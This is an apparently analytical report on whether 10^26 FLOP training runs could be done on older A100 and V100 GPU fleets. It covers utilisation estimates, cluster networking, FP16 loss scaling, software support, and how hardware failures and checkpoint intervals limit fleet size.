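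The total can also be checked against the hardware. At their dense peak, 25,000 A100s could perform between 6.1 × 10^25 and 6.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 to 100 days. A total of 2.15 × 10^25 therefore implies a utilisation of 32–35%, which agrees with the leaked text. With 20,000 chips, the same total implies 40–44%. The cluster size matters for scaling because the useful speed of each A100 is about 105 TFLOP/s with 25,000 chips and about 131 TFLOP/s with 20,000.

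This arithmetic also narrows Epoch's interval. To reach the upper end, 25,000 A100s would have had to average at least 65% of peak. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) put the practical ceiling for A100s at about 60%, even with all the optimisations developers had worked out by 2022. The lower end would mean 12–14% utilisation, which is poor but possible.

The reported layout is harder to confirm. SemiAnalysis describes tensor parallelism across eight chips and a pipeline of 15 stages, or 120 chips per replica. If those were 40 GB chips, each replica had 4.8 TB of memory. The 16-bit weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model take up 3.6 TB, and the gradients take up another 3.6 TB, so OpenAI would have had to shard some of this data across replicas.

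These checks show that the numbers are consistent with each other, but SemiAnalysis may have calculated some of them from the others. The estimate of total compute is probably right to within a factor of two.

### From GPT-4 to 10^26 and 10^27

A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 4.8 times the size of GPT-4's. The table shows GPT-4's run scaled up either by adding chips or by training for longer on the original cluster. Both options assume that utilisation stays the same.

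| Total compute | Multiple of GPT-4 | A100s for 90–100 days, if GPT-4 used 25,000 | A100s for 90–100 days, if GPT-4 used 20,000 | Time on GPT-4's own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 | 119,000 | 95,000 | 15 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 48 | 1.19 million | 950,000 | 12 years |

The lower count for 10^26 FLOP is close to the 93,000 A100s needed for a 100-day run at the planning figure of 40% utilisation. The higher count is a better guide if the leaked utilisation is correct. Clark's estimate of 62,000 chips assumes 60% utilisation, which looks too optimistic for a fleet this large.

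Epoch AI notes that training runs seldom exceed six months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in six months would take about 63,000 A100s at the lower utilisation. Training for 15 months on an existing cluster would require enough spare parts, but no new building or larger network. Any organisation that owned a cluster like GPT-4's could have passed 10^26 FLOP by training one model on it for about a year longer than OpenAI did. That may be the most realistic route for a developer who can't buy newer chips.

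### Measured speeds on other A100 clusters

For comparison with GPT-4's speed, *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024) reports 135 to 167 TFLOP/s per chip on clusters of 128 to 1,024 A100s. The paper describes a family of Arabic and English models from the Saudi Data and AI Authority. The speed depended on the number of chips and servers, the batch size and how the team divided the model.

| Run or test | A100s | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
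|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster, 13-billion-parameter model | 64 | 159 | 51% |
| The same model | 512 | 131 | 42% |
| Korthikanti and colleagues, trillion-parameter model | 512 | 175 | 56% |
| Bari and colleagues, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | 128–1,024 | 135–167 | 43–54% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, trillion-parameter model | 3,072 | 122 | 39% |
| GPT-4, if it used 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 124–138 | 40–44% |
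| GPT-4, if it used 25,000 chips | 25,000 | 100–111 | 32–35% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The two Fire-Flyer speeds come from the time per training step, and the GPT-4 rows come from the estimates above. If ALLaM's speeds include recalculated work, its useful speeds were lower. Still, the small clusters mostly ran at 40–55% of peak and the largest ones at 30–45%.

Part of the decline comes from the limit on batch size, which leaves each chip in a larger fleet with less work per step. Engineers also have to cut the model's matrices into smaller pieces. Epoch AI explains that multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving the width therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. If the pieces are small enough, the chip spends much of its time waiting for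 data.

Larger networks also have slower links between groups of chips. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 chips in eight groups, with full-speed links within each group and links seven times slower between groups. Slow or broken chips also interrupt larger clusters more often.

ALLaM also shows how much compute can be used outside the final training runs. By the 6ND rule, the four models needed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.0 to 1.3 million A100-hours at the measured speeds. Bari and colleagues put the whole training period at 5 million hours. Experiments, restarts and fine-tuning probably account for much of the difference. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. A developer planning a 10^26 FLOP run would also need chips for work outside the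 final run.

### Fire-Flyer: 10,000 A100s without full NVLink

Clusters like GPT-4's use expensive servers in which NVLink connects all eight chips. In 2021, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built a cheaper A100 cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, which has about 10,000 A100s on PCIe cards in 1,250 servers (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*). DeepSeek originally used no NVLink because the smaller models of the time did not need it. When it started training large language models, it added NVLink bridges that connect the cards in pairs.

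The next table compares the design with one based on the DGX-A100, Nvidia's standard server. An and colleagues give prices in relative units.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 design |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 600 GB/s, within pairs | 600 GB/s, among all eight chips |
| InfiniBand per server | one 200 Gbit/s card | nine 200 Gbit/s cards |
| Measured speed on 16-bit matrices | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
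| Power per server | 2.5 kW | 4.2 kW |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

DeepSeek gave up about a sixth of the chips' speed and halved the cost. The network accounts for about a third of the saving. DeepSeek divided the cluster into two zones with only a few links between them to save on switches. Its scheduling software lets at most one job at a time run across both zones.

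The main loss is bandwidth. With Nvidia's standard communication software, servers averaged their gradients at only 1.6 to 4.8 GB per second, partly because the CPUs passed data slowly between the A100s and the network card. DeepSeek wrote its own software, HFReduce, which copies the gradients from all eight cards into the server's main memory. The CPU adds them up there, exchanges the sums with other servers and sends the result back to the cards. This raised the speed to between 6.3 and 8.1 GB per second, and above 10 with the NVLink bridges. HFReduce also leaves the A100s free to keep calculating during the exchange.

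Pipeline parallelism raised a different problem, because the eight cards in each server share one network connection. DeepSeek assigned those cards to different replicas of the model so that they send their results at different times. With a four-stage pipeline and a 13-billion-parameter model, going from 64 to 512 cards cut the time per step from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues report a scaling efficiency of 91%, but the step times give 82%. For a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, efficiency relative to 40 cards was 93% at 320 cards and 76% at 640.

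These are good results for cheap hardware. With 512 cards, each A100 still did 131 TFLOP/s of useful work, and at that speed all 10,000 A100s would take about 2.4 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the largest language-model test An and colleagues describe used 640 cards, and their models were small enough to need little or no tensor parallelism.

The 0.91-trillion-parameter example model would be a much worse fit for the design. With fast links only between pairs, each layer would have to be split across two chips instead of eight. A pipeline with one layer per pair would have 116 stages, and the model would fit on 40 GB cards only with full recomputation. In a fleet of 93,000 chips, each pipeline would get about 13 passages per step. Keeping all 116 stages busy would require cutting them into pieces of around 120 tokens, far below the 400 at which an A100 server starts to lose efficiency. A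 year-long run would need only about a quarter as many chips, so each pipeline would get about four times as much text and the pieces could be large enough to avoid this loss.

A Fire-Flyer design could therefore probably reach 10^26 FLOP slowly, but would waste much of its speed in a 100-day run. This is consistent with DeepSeek's plan to give its next-generation servers, meant for large mixture-of-experts models, one network card per GPU instead of one for every eight.

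### What would stop a run on 100,000 A100s

In principle, even chips much weaker than the A100 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used the same model of data movement to test the GTX 580, a gaming card from the early 2010s with 3 GB of memory. They found that 16 million of these cards could complete the run in three months at more than 80% of their achievable speed. The cards alone would have cost about $5 billion. The simulation assumes ideal conditions, with no failures, and nobody could have powered or housed that many cards. Still, the result suggests that practical obstacles limit a training run long before the chip's design does.

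For A100s, those obstacles were large in 2022 but not prohibitive for the biggest companies. In January 2023, before GPT-4's release, Patel estimated that 100,000 A100s could train a dense trillion-parameter model in about three months. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Patel expected the run to cost about $300 million at $1.50 per chip-hour and the hardware to cost a few billion dollars, which he judged feasible for the largest technology companies. The estimate implies a utilisation of about 53% of peak. At the one-third utilisation GPT-4 reportedly achieved, the same run would cost nearly $500 million.

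Buying the chips is a bigger barrier than using them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, while depreciation and electricity during the run came to only $40 million. They assume that connections between servers make up 19% of the cost of such a cluster. Scaling the purchase price up by 4.8 to reach 10^26 FLOP gives about $3.8 billion.

The network would be larger than GPT-4's but not fundamentally different. With 40-port switches like DeepSeek's, two layers of switches can provide 800 full-speed connections, three layers 16,000 and four layers 320,000. At one connection per chip, a cluster of 25,000 A100s needs four layers, which would also be enough for 119,000. In practice, builders save money by using slower links between groups of chips and sending only data-parallel traffic over them.

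Power and space are also manageable at this scale. At the 4.2 kW per server that DeepSeek reports for the DGX-A100, 119,000 chips would draw about 62 megawatts, plus cooling and network equipment. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, more than any single data-centre building could handle in mid-2024, so companies spread such clusters over several buildings on one campus. According to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), the leading clusters had reached 100,000 chips by September 2024, and construction time, permits and power were among the main constraints on building larger ones.

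The first known training runs above 10^26 FLOP used H100s. Epoch AI's database lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, Epoch estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Grok 3 was trained on about as many chips as a 10^26 FLOP run on A100s would need, though with faster links, and this is the best evidence that 100,000 A100s could also work together.

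By the time companies could build clusters of that size, A100s were a poor choice. An H100 does the work of three to six A100s, depending on the number format, so the same run needs fewer servers, switches and buildings. Newer sites outperform A100 clusters by even more. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month, a rate that would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

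A three-month run of 10^27 FLOP would take around a million A100s, which would have cost more than $30 billion at 2022 prices. The servers alone would draw 500 to 600 megawatts. The simulated limit for A100s is 30 times higher than 10^27 FLOP, so the chips could in principle do the run efficiently. The difficulty would be finding that many A100s and connecting them.

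## GPT-3 on V100s: what the 2017 generation can do

Before training GPT-4 on A100s, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in a cluster that Microsoft provided. GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 320 times as large. OpenAI later disclosed how fast the chips ran, which makes GPT-3 a better guide to the speed of a V100 fleet than the datasheet.

### GPT-3's training run

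*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The published compute total can easily be checked with the rule C = 6ND, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, obtained the figure of 24.6 TFLOP/s per V100, a fifth of the peak, from OpenAI. At that speed, the run took about 3.5 million chip-hours. They calculated a duration of 14.8 days by assuming 10,000 V100s, a number suggested by an Nvidia press release, but 1,000 chips running for 148 days would fit the data equally well. Each chip drew 330 watts, including its share of the server, and their estimate of the electricity used, 1,287 megawatt-hours, is the same either way.

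*Carbontracker* (2020) used the peak speed of 130 TFLOP/s instead, and so underestimated the chip time by a factor of five.

A utilisation of 20% was low even at the time. Google's TPU v3 had almost the same peak as the V100, 123 TFLOP/s, and Patterson and colleagues measured it running at 34 to 48 TFLOP/s on four large language models. The comparison is rough because those models were either much smaller than GPT-3 or mixtures of experts.

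### Other measured speeds

Other groups have reported higher speeds on V100s. The first row of the table comes from *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019), which introduced Nvidia's method of tensor parallelism. Its experiments ran on a slightly faster version of the chip, with a peak of about 130 TFLOP/s.

| Test | V100s | Reported speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
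| Shoeybi and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 1 | 39 | 30% |
| The same, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 | 29.5 | 23% |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues (2019), 8 to 100 billion parameters | 400 | 37.5 | 30% |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), up to 20 trillion parameters | 512 | 34–49 | 27–39% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | perhaps 10,000 | 24.6 | 20% |

The higher figures probably overstate the useful speed. Shoeybi and colleagues' 8.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 36 billion tokens in 2.1 days on 512 chips. By the 6ND rule, that is 19 TFLOP/s per chip, or 15% of peak. Recomputing activations during the backward pass would explain most of the difference, if the reported speed counts that work. Rajbhandari and colleagues also recomputed activations. If their figures count that work too, their best useful speeds were about 28 TFLOP/s in 2019 and 37 in 2021.

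The usual planning figure of 40% utilisation, or 50 TFLOP/s per chip, looks too high for V100s. At 37 TFLOP/s per chip, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 310,000 chips, compared with 470,000 at GPT-3's training speed.

### Summit and the size of the fleet

No known V100 machine comes close to those numbers. One of the largest was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It had 4,608 servers with six V100s each, or 27,648 chips, according to *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025). The table shows how long all 27,648 chips would take at a constant speed.

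| Total compute | At 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip | At 50 TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 5 days | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 170 days | 84 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 47 years | 23 years |

At the speed each V100 reached in training GPT-3, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 17 supercomputers the size of Summit. But a single Summit running for a year would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate for GPT-4's training and is about twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

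Language-model projects used only part of the machine. *ProtTrans* (2020) describes reserving 936 servers, or 5,616 V100s, to train models of protein sequences. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes using 3,072 of the V100s to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens. That run took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of GPT-3's total.

Weber and colleagues could not use all of Summit because other projects were running on it. They were also limited by slow links between its servers, which exchanged data at 23 GB per second, or about 4 GB per second for each chip. The A100 cluster on which Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model had 25 GB per second for each chip. Weber and colleagues also found that they could not add more chips without a larger batch, which would have made the model learn less from each token. They split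 each copy of the model into 12 pipeline stages of two chips, so 3,072 chips held 128 copies. With a batch of 4 million tokens and passages of 2,048 tokens, each copy processed only about 16 passages per step, so a simple pipeline schedule would leave the chips idle about 41% of the time.

A larger model can use more chips, but the same problem returns at 470,000 V100s. If the developer laid out the 0.91-trillion-parameter example model as on A100s, with eight chips for every two layers, the V100s would form about 1,000 replicas, each getting some 11,000 tokens per step. To keep all 58 pipeline stages busy, the developer would have to cut that text into pieces of about 95 tokens. An A100 server starts to lose efficiency below about 400 tokens per piece, and a V100 server's limit should be only somewhat lower. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, the efficient limit for V100s was far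 above 10^26 FLOP, but the simulation assumed better layouts than this and a faster network than Summit's.

Extending the run to two years would avoid much of this loss, because each pipeline would get seven times as much text per step. At GPT-3's speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would still take about 64,000 V100s, more than twice as many as the Summit supercomputer had.

Storage would not slow such a run, because a V100 training a model the size of GPT-3 processes only about 23 tokens, or roughly 100 bytes, per second. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019) reports that Summit's shared storage was too slow for its scientific data, but each chip was processing over 0.5 GB of that data per second.

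### The narrow range of FP16

The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with Tensor Cores, which multiply FP16 matrices and can keep the running sums in 32-bit precision. The V100's Tensor Cores don't support BF16. GPT-3's training must have used them, because its measured speed per GPU was higher than the V100's 32-bit peak of about 16 TFLOP/s.

A floating-point number consists of digits and an exponent, which sets its size. FP16 has only five bits for the exponent. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) explains that in FP16, values smaller than about 6 × 10^-8 become zero and the largest possible value is 65,504. BF16 goes down to about 10^-38. The difference matters because gradients are often very small, and a parameter stops learning when its gradient rounds to zero.

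Loss scaling solves this problem. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and multiplying it by a constant multiplies every gradient by the same constant. If the software multiplies the loss by 32,768 before the backward pass, a gradient of 10^-8 becomes 3.3 × 10^-4, which FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradients by 32,768 in 32-bit precision and uses them to update a 32-bit copy of the weights.

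If the factor is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. A factor of 32,768, for example, would scale a gradient of 3 to 98,304. Most software therefore adjusts the factor during training, using a procedure described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). When the software finds an infinite or invalid gradient, it skips that update and reduces the factor. After a set number of updates without an overflow, it raises the factor again.

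Narang and colleagues tested the method on networks for images, speech and text. One image detector failed to train in FP16 without scaling, but matched its 32-bit accuracy with a scaling factor of 8. The models they tested were far smaller than GPT-3. Scaling also does not always preserve enough of the gradients. In a worked example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), more than a third of a network's gradients still vanish after scaling by 65,536.

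### What loss scaling costs

The extra multiplications take almost no time. A skipped update wastes a whole batch of computation, but this matters little if it happens rarely. The larger drawbacks are the engineering work, the risk of a failed run and possibly a worse model.

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021) describes these difficulties for DALL-E, OpenAI's first image generator, which had 12 billion parameters. It calls 16-bit training beyond one billion parameters "the most challenging part of this project". Gradients varied so much in size between layers that no single scaling factor suited them all, so the team gave each block of layers its own. The paper notes that ordinary loss scaling is enough for text-only language models of the same size.

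GPT-3 finished training on V100s with 175 billion parameters. But *BLOOM* (2022), which describes an open multilingual model, reports that earlier experiments on V100s with 104 billion parameters became unstable and never recovered. The suspected cause was overflow in FP16, and the problem disappeared after the project moved to A100s and BF16. Loss scaling doesn't prevent overflow in the forward pass, because it only changes the size of the gradients.

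Weber and colleagues kept their run stable with loss scaling and a lower learning rate, which makes the correction at each step smaller. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's Llama-7B on a set of standard tests, although they had tried to reproduce Llama's training data. They attribute the gap partly to FP16 and partly to differences in the data, but their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. If FP16 makes models worse, a 10^26 FLOP run on V100s would produce a weaker model than the same run on A100s.

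### Memory

Besides lacking FP8, the V100 is short of memory, even for some small models. *Lotus* (2026), a forecasting project, trained language models of up to about a billion parameters on servers with four V100s. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, took up 31.3 GB on each chip. Most of this came from its vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, because training calculates a score for every possible token at every position in the text. Summit's V100s had 16 GB each, so that configuration would not have fitted on them. A developer can reduce the batch or split the vocabulary across chips, though this slows training or adds traffic between chips.

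### Software support

Nvidia is gradually dropping Volta, the V100's architecture, from CUDA, its software for programming GPUs. The release notes for CUDA 12.9, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, describe Volta as "feature-complete with no further enhancements planned". CUDA 13.0, released in 2025, can no longer compile programs for it. But according to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, programs built with version 12.9 or earlier will still run as long as the driver supports the chip. One branch of the driver will support it until mid-2028.

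PyTorch, the library most developers use to write training code, has also reduced its support for Volta. Version 2.11 removed Volta from its CUDA 12.8 builds because Nvidia's newer library of neural-network routines no longer supports it, as the project explains in *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. Version 2.12, from 2026, still works on V100s through a legacy build for CUDA 12.6.

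Some important software, such as FlashAttention-2, never supported the V100. FlashAttention-2 speeds up the comparison of tokens by accessing the chip's main memory less often. It can't run on the V100 because that chip's Tensor Cores handle matrices of different shapes from the ones it uses. *SparkAttention* (2025) describes a replacement written for the V100 and notes that large cloud providers still had many of these chips.

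A developer that could afford hundreds of thousands of V100s could also afford to maintain old software and write the missing parts. But it would have to adapt each new method itself and, after mid-2028, keep the driver working without Nvidia's help.

### Possible, but a poor choice

A 10^26 FLOP run on V100s is physically possible, and the main obstacle is the number of chips it would need. GPT-3 was trained on V100s, and a larger model could be trained without the features they lack.

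Newer data-centre chips are better in every respect that matters for training. At the speeds reported for GPT-4, one A100 does the work of four or five V100s. The gap with current chips is much wider. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports an Nvidia test of a two-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on 12,288 GB300s, recent data-centre chips with about 298 GB of memory each. Working mostly in 8-bit, each chip averaged about 1,060 TFLOP/s, as much as 43 of GPT-3's V100s. If it sustained that speed, the cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 89 days.

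V100s would probably suit a very large model better than RTX 3090 gaming cards, because they have a higher 16-bit peak and much faster links within a server. The newer RTX 5090s in Luo and colleagues' cluster reached almost eight times the speed per chip of GPT-3's V100s, though with a far smaller model.

V100s would therefore make sense only for a developer who already owned a great many of them or couldn't get anything better. A more realistic target for that developer would be 10^25 FLOP. A fleet the size of Summit could reach it in about six months if each GPU ran as fast as in GPT-3's training. A 10^27 run would take the same fleet 47 years.

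## Meta's A100 clusters and the effect of hardware failures

The chip counts so far assume that no chip fails. But the chips compute in sync, so one broken chip or cable stops them all. Engineers then have to replace the faulty server, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since.

Older chips suffer more failures over a run because they need more chip-hours to finish it. Suppose every kind of chip failed once per 50,000 hours, about the rate Meta recorded for its H100s. A 10^26 FLOP run would then have about 1,400 failures on H100s, 4,500 on A100s and 22,600 on V100s running at the speed they reached in training GPT-3. Using fewer chips would not reduce these totals, because the run would take longer.

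### Eleven months on 24,000 A100s

The best public record for A100s comes from two research clusters at Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyses 11 months of data from RSC-1, which has about 16,000 A100s, and RSC-2, which has about 8,000. In that time the clusters ran 4 million jobs, totalling more than 150 million GPU-hours. Most jobs were small, and the largest used about 4,000 GPUs.

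Software tests each server every five minutes. If a server fails a serious test, the scheduler removes it and restarts the job elsewhere. The most common identified causes were InfiniBand links, connections to file storage, GPU memory and the PCIe links inside servers, but many failures had no identified cause. Infrastructure failures hit only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the computing time, because a job that uses more servers is more likely to include one that fails.

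Kokolis and colleagues fitted a simple model to these records:

mean time to failure = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days, and RSC-2 had 2.34. With eight A100s per server, that is one failure per 29,500 GPU-hours on RSC-1 and one per 82,000 on RSC-2. RSC-1's GPUs also needed replacing about three times as often, which leads the team to suspect that its workloads strained them more.

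At RSC-1's failure rate, the model gives 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for one on 131,072. The model matched the records for jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs, but a fleet of 93,000 A100s is about 23 times larger than the largest of those jobs. One published figure, 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, doesn't fit. The model gives 29 hours for jobs of that size, and the paper gives around 10 hours for 4,096-GPU jobs.

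RSC-1's failure rate also varied widely around the average, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days. It rose during a driver bug and again later, when a handful of servers had bad InfiniBand links, and fell after each problem ended. At the highest rate, a cluster of 93,000 A100s would have a failure every seven minutes.

### Failure rates in other training runs

Meta's Llama 3 is the best-documented single run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta planned 47 of these, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or about one per 65,000 GPU-hours, and the rest to other causes such as software bugs.

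Failures disrupted the training of an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100s much more than that of Llama 3. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports more than 105 restarts, one every 14 hours. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), dealing with failures took 56% of the training time. The difference is probably due more to Meta's experience and tools than to the chips, and a developer new to large clusters might start closer to the OPT-175B figure.

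Meta has since trained on larger fleets. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs, but a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000. If each server holds eight GPUs, the larger fleet failed almost three times as often per GPU. The paper does not explain the difference, but it means the failure rate per GPU may not stay constant as fleets grow.

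The table shows how often two fleets of old chips would stop at each of these rates.

| Source of the rate | GPU-hours per interruption | 93,000 A100s would stop every | 470,000 V100s would stop every |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | 14,000 | 9 min | 2 min |
| RSC-1, A100s | 29,500 | 19 min | 4 min |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 19 min | 4 min |
| Llama 3, all unexpected causes | 50,000 | 32 min | 6 min |
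| Llama 3, hardware only | 65,000 | 42 min | 8 min |
| RSC-2, A100s | 82,000 | 53 min | 10 min |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 54 min | 11 min |

It is unclear whether A100s are more reliable than H100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Alibaba's experience that H100s run twice as long as A100s before failing. Both could be true, because most memory errors need not stop a job and many failures are unrelated to memory.

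Network links are another uncertain part of the total. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one in under half an hour. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports a much lower failure rate for Alibaba's links, 0.057% a month, at which 93,000 links would produce one failure about every 14 hours.

A run can also lose time without stopping. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a base model on 8,192 GB200s, recent Nvidia data-centre chips. The run achieved 90% of its ideal speed and lost 51 hours in total. The cluster did no training for 14 of those hours and spent 6.5 repeating work after failures. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from running slowly because of checkpointing, network problems, memory shortages and failing hardware. Microsoft AI doesn't give the number of failures, so the run can't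 be added to the table.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let c be the time to save a checkpoint, t the training time between saves and M the mean time between failures. Each interval costs one save, or c/t of the training time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys t/2 of work every M. Together:

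time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives −c/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, and therefore:

best interval = √(2cM)

time lost at that interval = √(2c/M)

Suppose saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and chips fail at the Llama 3 rate. The 93,000 A100s would have a failure every 32 minutes on average, so a run on them should save a checkpoint every 5.7 minutes. Saves and failures would add about 18% to the training time. The 470,000 V100s would have a failure every 6.4 minutes, so a run on them should save every 2.5 minutes and would take about 40% longer.

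This approximation assumes that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures, so that a second failure rarely happens while the fleet is repeating the same interval. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives an exact formula that allows for repeated failures, which raises the estimated loss for the V100s only slightly, to 42%. The gap widens as saves get slower. If a save took as long as the average time between failures, the approximation would give a loss of 141% and the exact formula 172%.

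### Whether failures limit the size of a fleet

Epoch AI uses this mathematics to argue that failures will not stop training runs from growing. It estimates that Llama 3 could save a checkpoint in 2.5 seconds, which makes the best interval between checkpoints about four minutes and gives a loss of 2.1%. With the same model and saving time, failures would take up more time than training once a fleet exceeded about 70 million GPUs. The limit rises to 560 million if each GPU copies its state into the memory of four others instead of writing it to storage. Epoch AI finds no practical limit if developers also train larger models on the larger fleets.

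The argument about saving checkpoints also holds for old chips. The 0.91-trillion-parameter example model has about 11 TB of state to save, consisting of the 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages. Writing that in 30 seconds requires a storage speed of 365 GB per second, well below the 2 TB per second that Epoch AI cites for Meta. Copying the state between chips would be faster still. Spread evenly over 93,000 A100s, it comes to 118 MB per chip, and each chip could send four copies of its share in about 0.02 seconds over a 200 Gbit/s link. Copying would take about as long on 470,000 V100s with links as slow as Summit's.

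But these limits leave out restart time, which matters more. Llama 3's effective training time was only "higher than 90%", so the run may have lost several times the 2.1% that Epoch AI calculates for saving checkpoints and repeating work. A 10% loss would average about 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions.

Restarts also get slower as fleets grow. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes with about 98,000 H100s, even with spare servers standing by. Opening the connections between all the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If that time grew only in proportion to the number of chips, 470,000 V100s would need 16 minutes to connect, more than twice their average time between failures.

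To include restarts, let r be the time each one takes, and allow chips to fail during restarts and saves as well as during training. If failures are random, the standard result is:

total time / useful training time = (M/t) × e^(r/M) × (e^((t+c)/M) − 1)

The next table applies it with 30-second saves and 10-minute restarts. The useful share is the fraction of total time spent on new training.

| Fleet | GPU-hours per failure | Best interval | Loss without restarts | Useful share with restarts |
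|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s | 50,000 | 11 min | 9% | 84% |
| 93,000 A100s | 82,000 | 7.3 min | 14% | 72% |
| 93,000 A100s | 50,000 | 5.7 min | 18% | 61% |
| 93,000 A100s | 29,500 | 4.4 min | 23% | 47% |
| 470,000 V100s | 82,000 | 3.2 min | 31% | 28% |
| 470,000 V100s | 50,000 | 2.5 min | 40% | 14% |
| 470,000 V100s | 29,500 | 1.9 min | 52% | 4% |

*Intervals and losses use the simple formula. Useful shares use the full one.*

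At the Llama 3 rate, a run that should take 93,000 A100s 100 days would take about 163 days. That is close to Clark's allowance of 1.5 times the basic cost. The GPT-4-based estimate of 119,000 A100s already includes some of this loss, because it is based on the full length of OpenAI's run, including time lost to failures.

Hardware failures would lengthen the V100 run from 100 days to two years. With 64,000 V100s, the run would take about 2.9 years, so using seven times as many chips would shorten it by less than a third.

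Under these assumptions, which include restarting all the chips after every failure, adding chips stops helping at about 250,000. Beyond that point, a larger fleet finishes later because the extra failures waste more computing time than the extra chips add. The fastest possible 10^26 FLOP run would take about 19 months on V100s and just under four months on A100s. A 10^27 FLOP run on A100s would take more than three years, however many the developer had.

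### Restarting one replica at a time

Salpekar and colleagues restart only the replica that contains the fault, and the other replicas continue training without it. When the repaired replica returns, it copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a zero gradient for that step, after which all the replicas match again.

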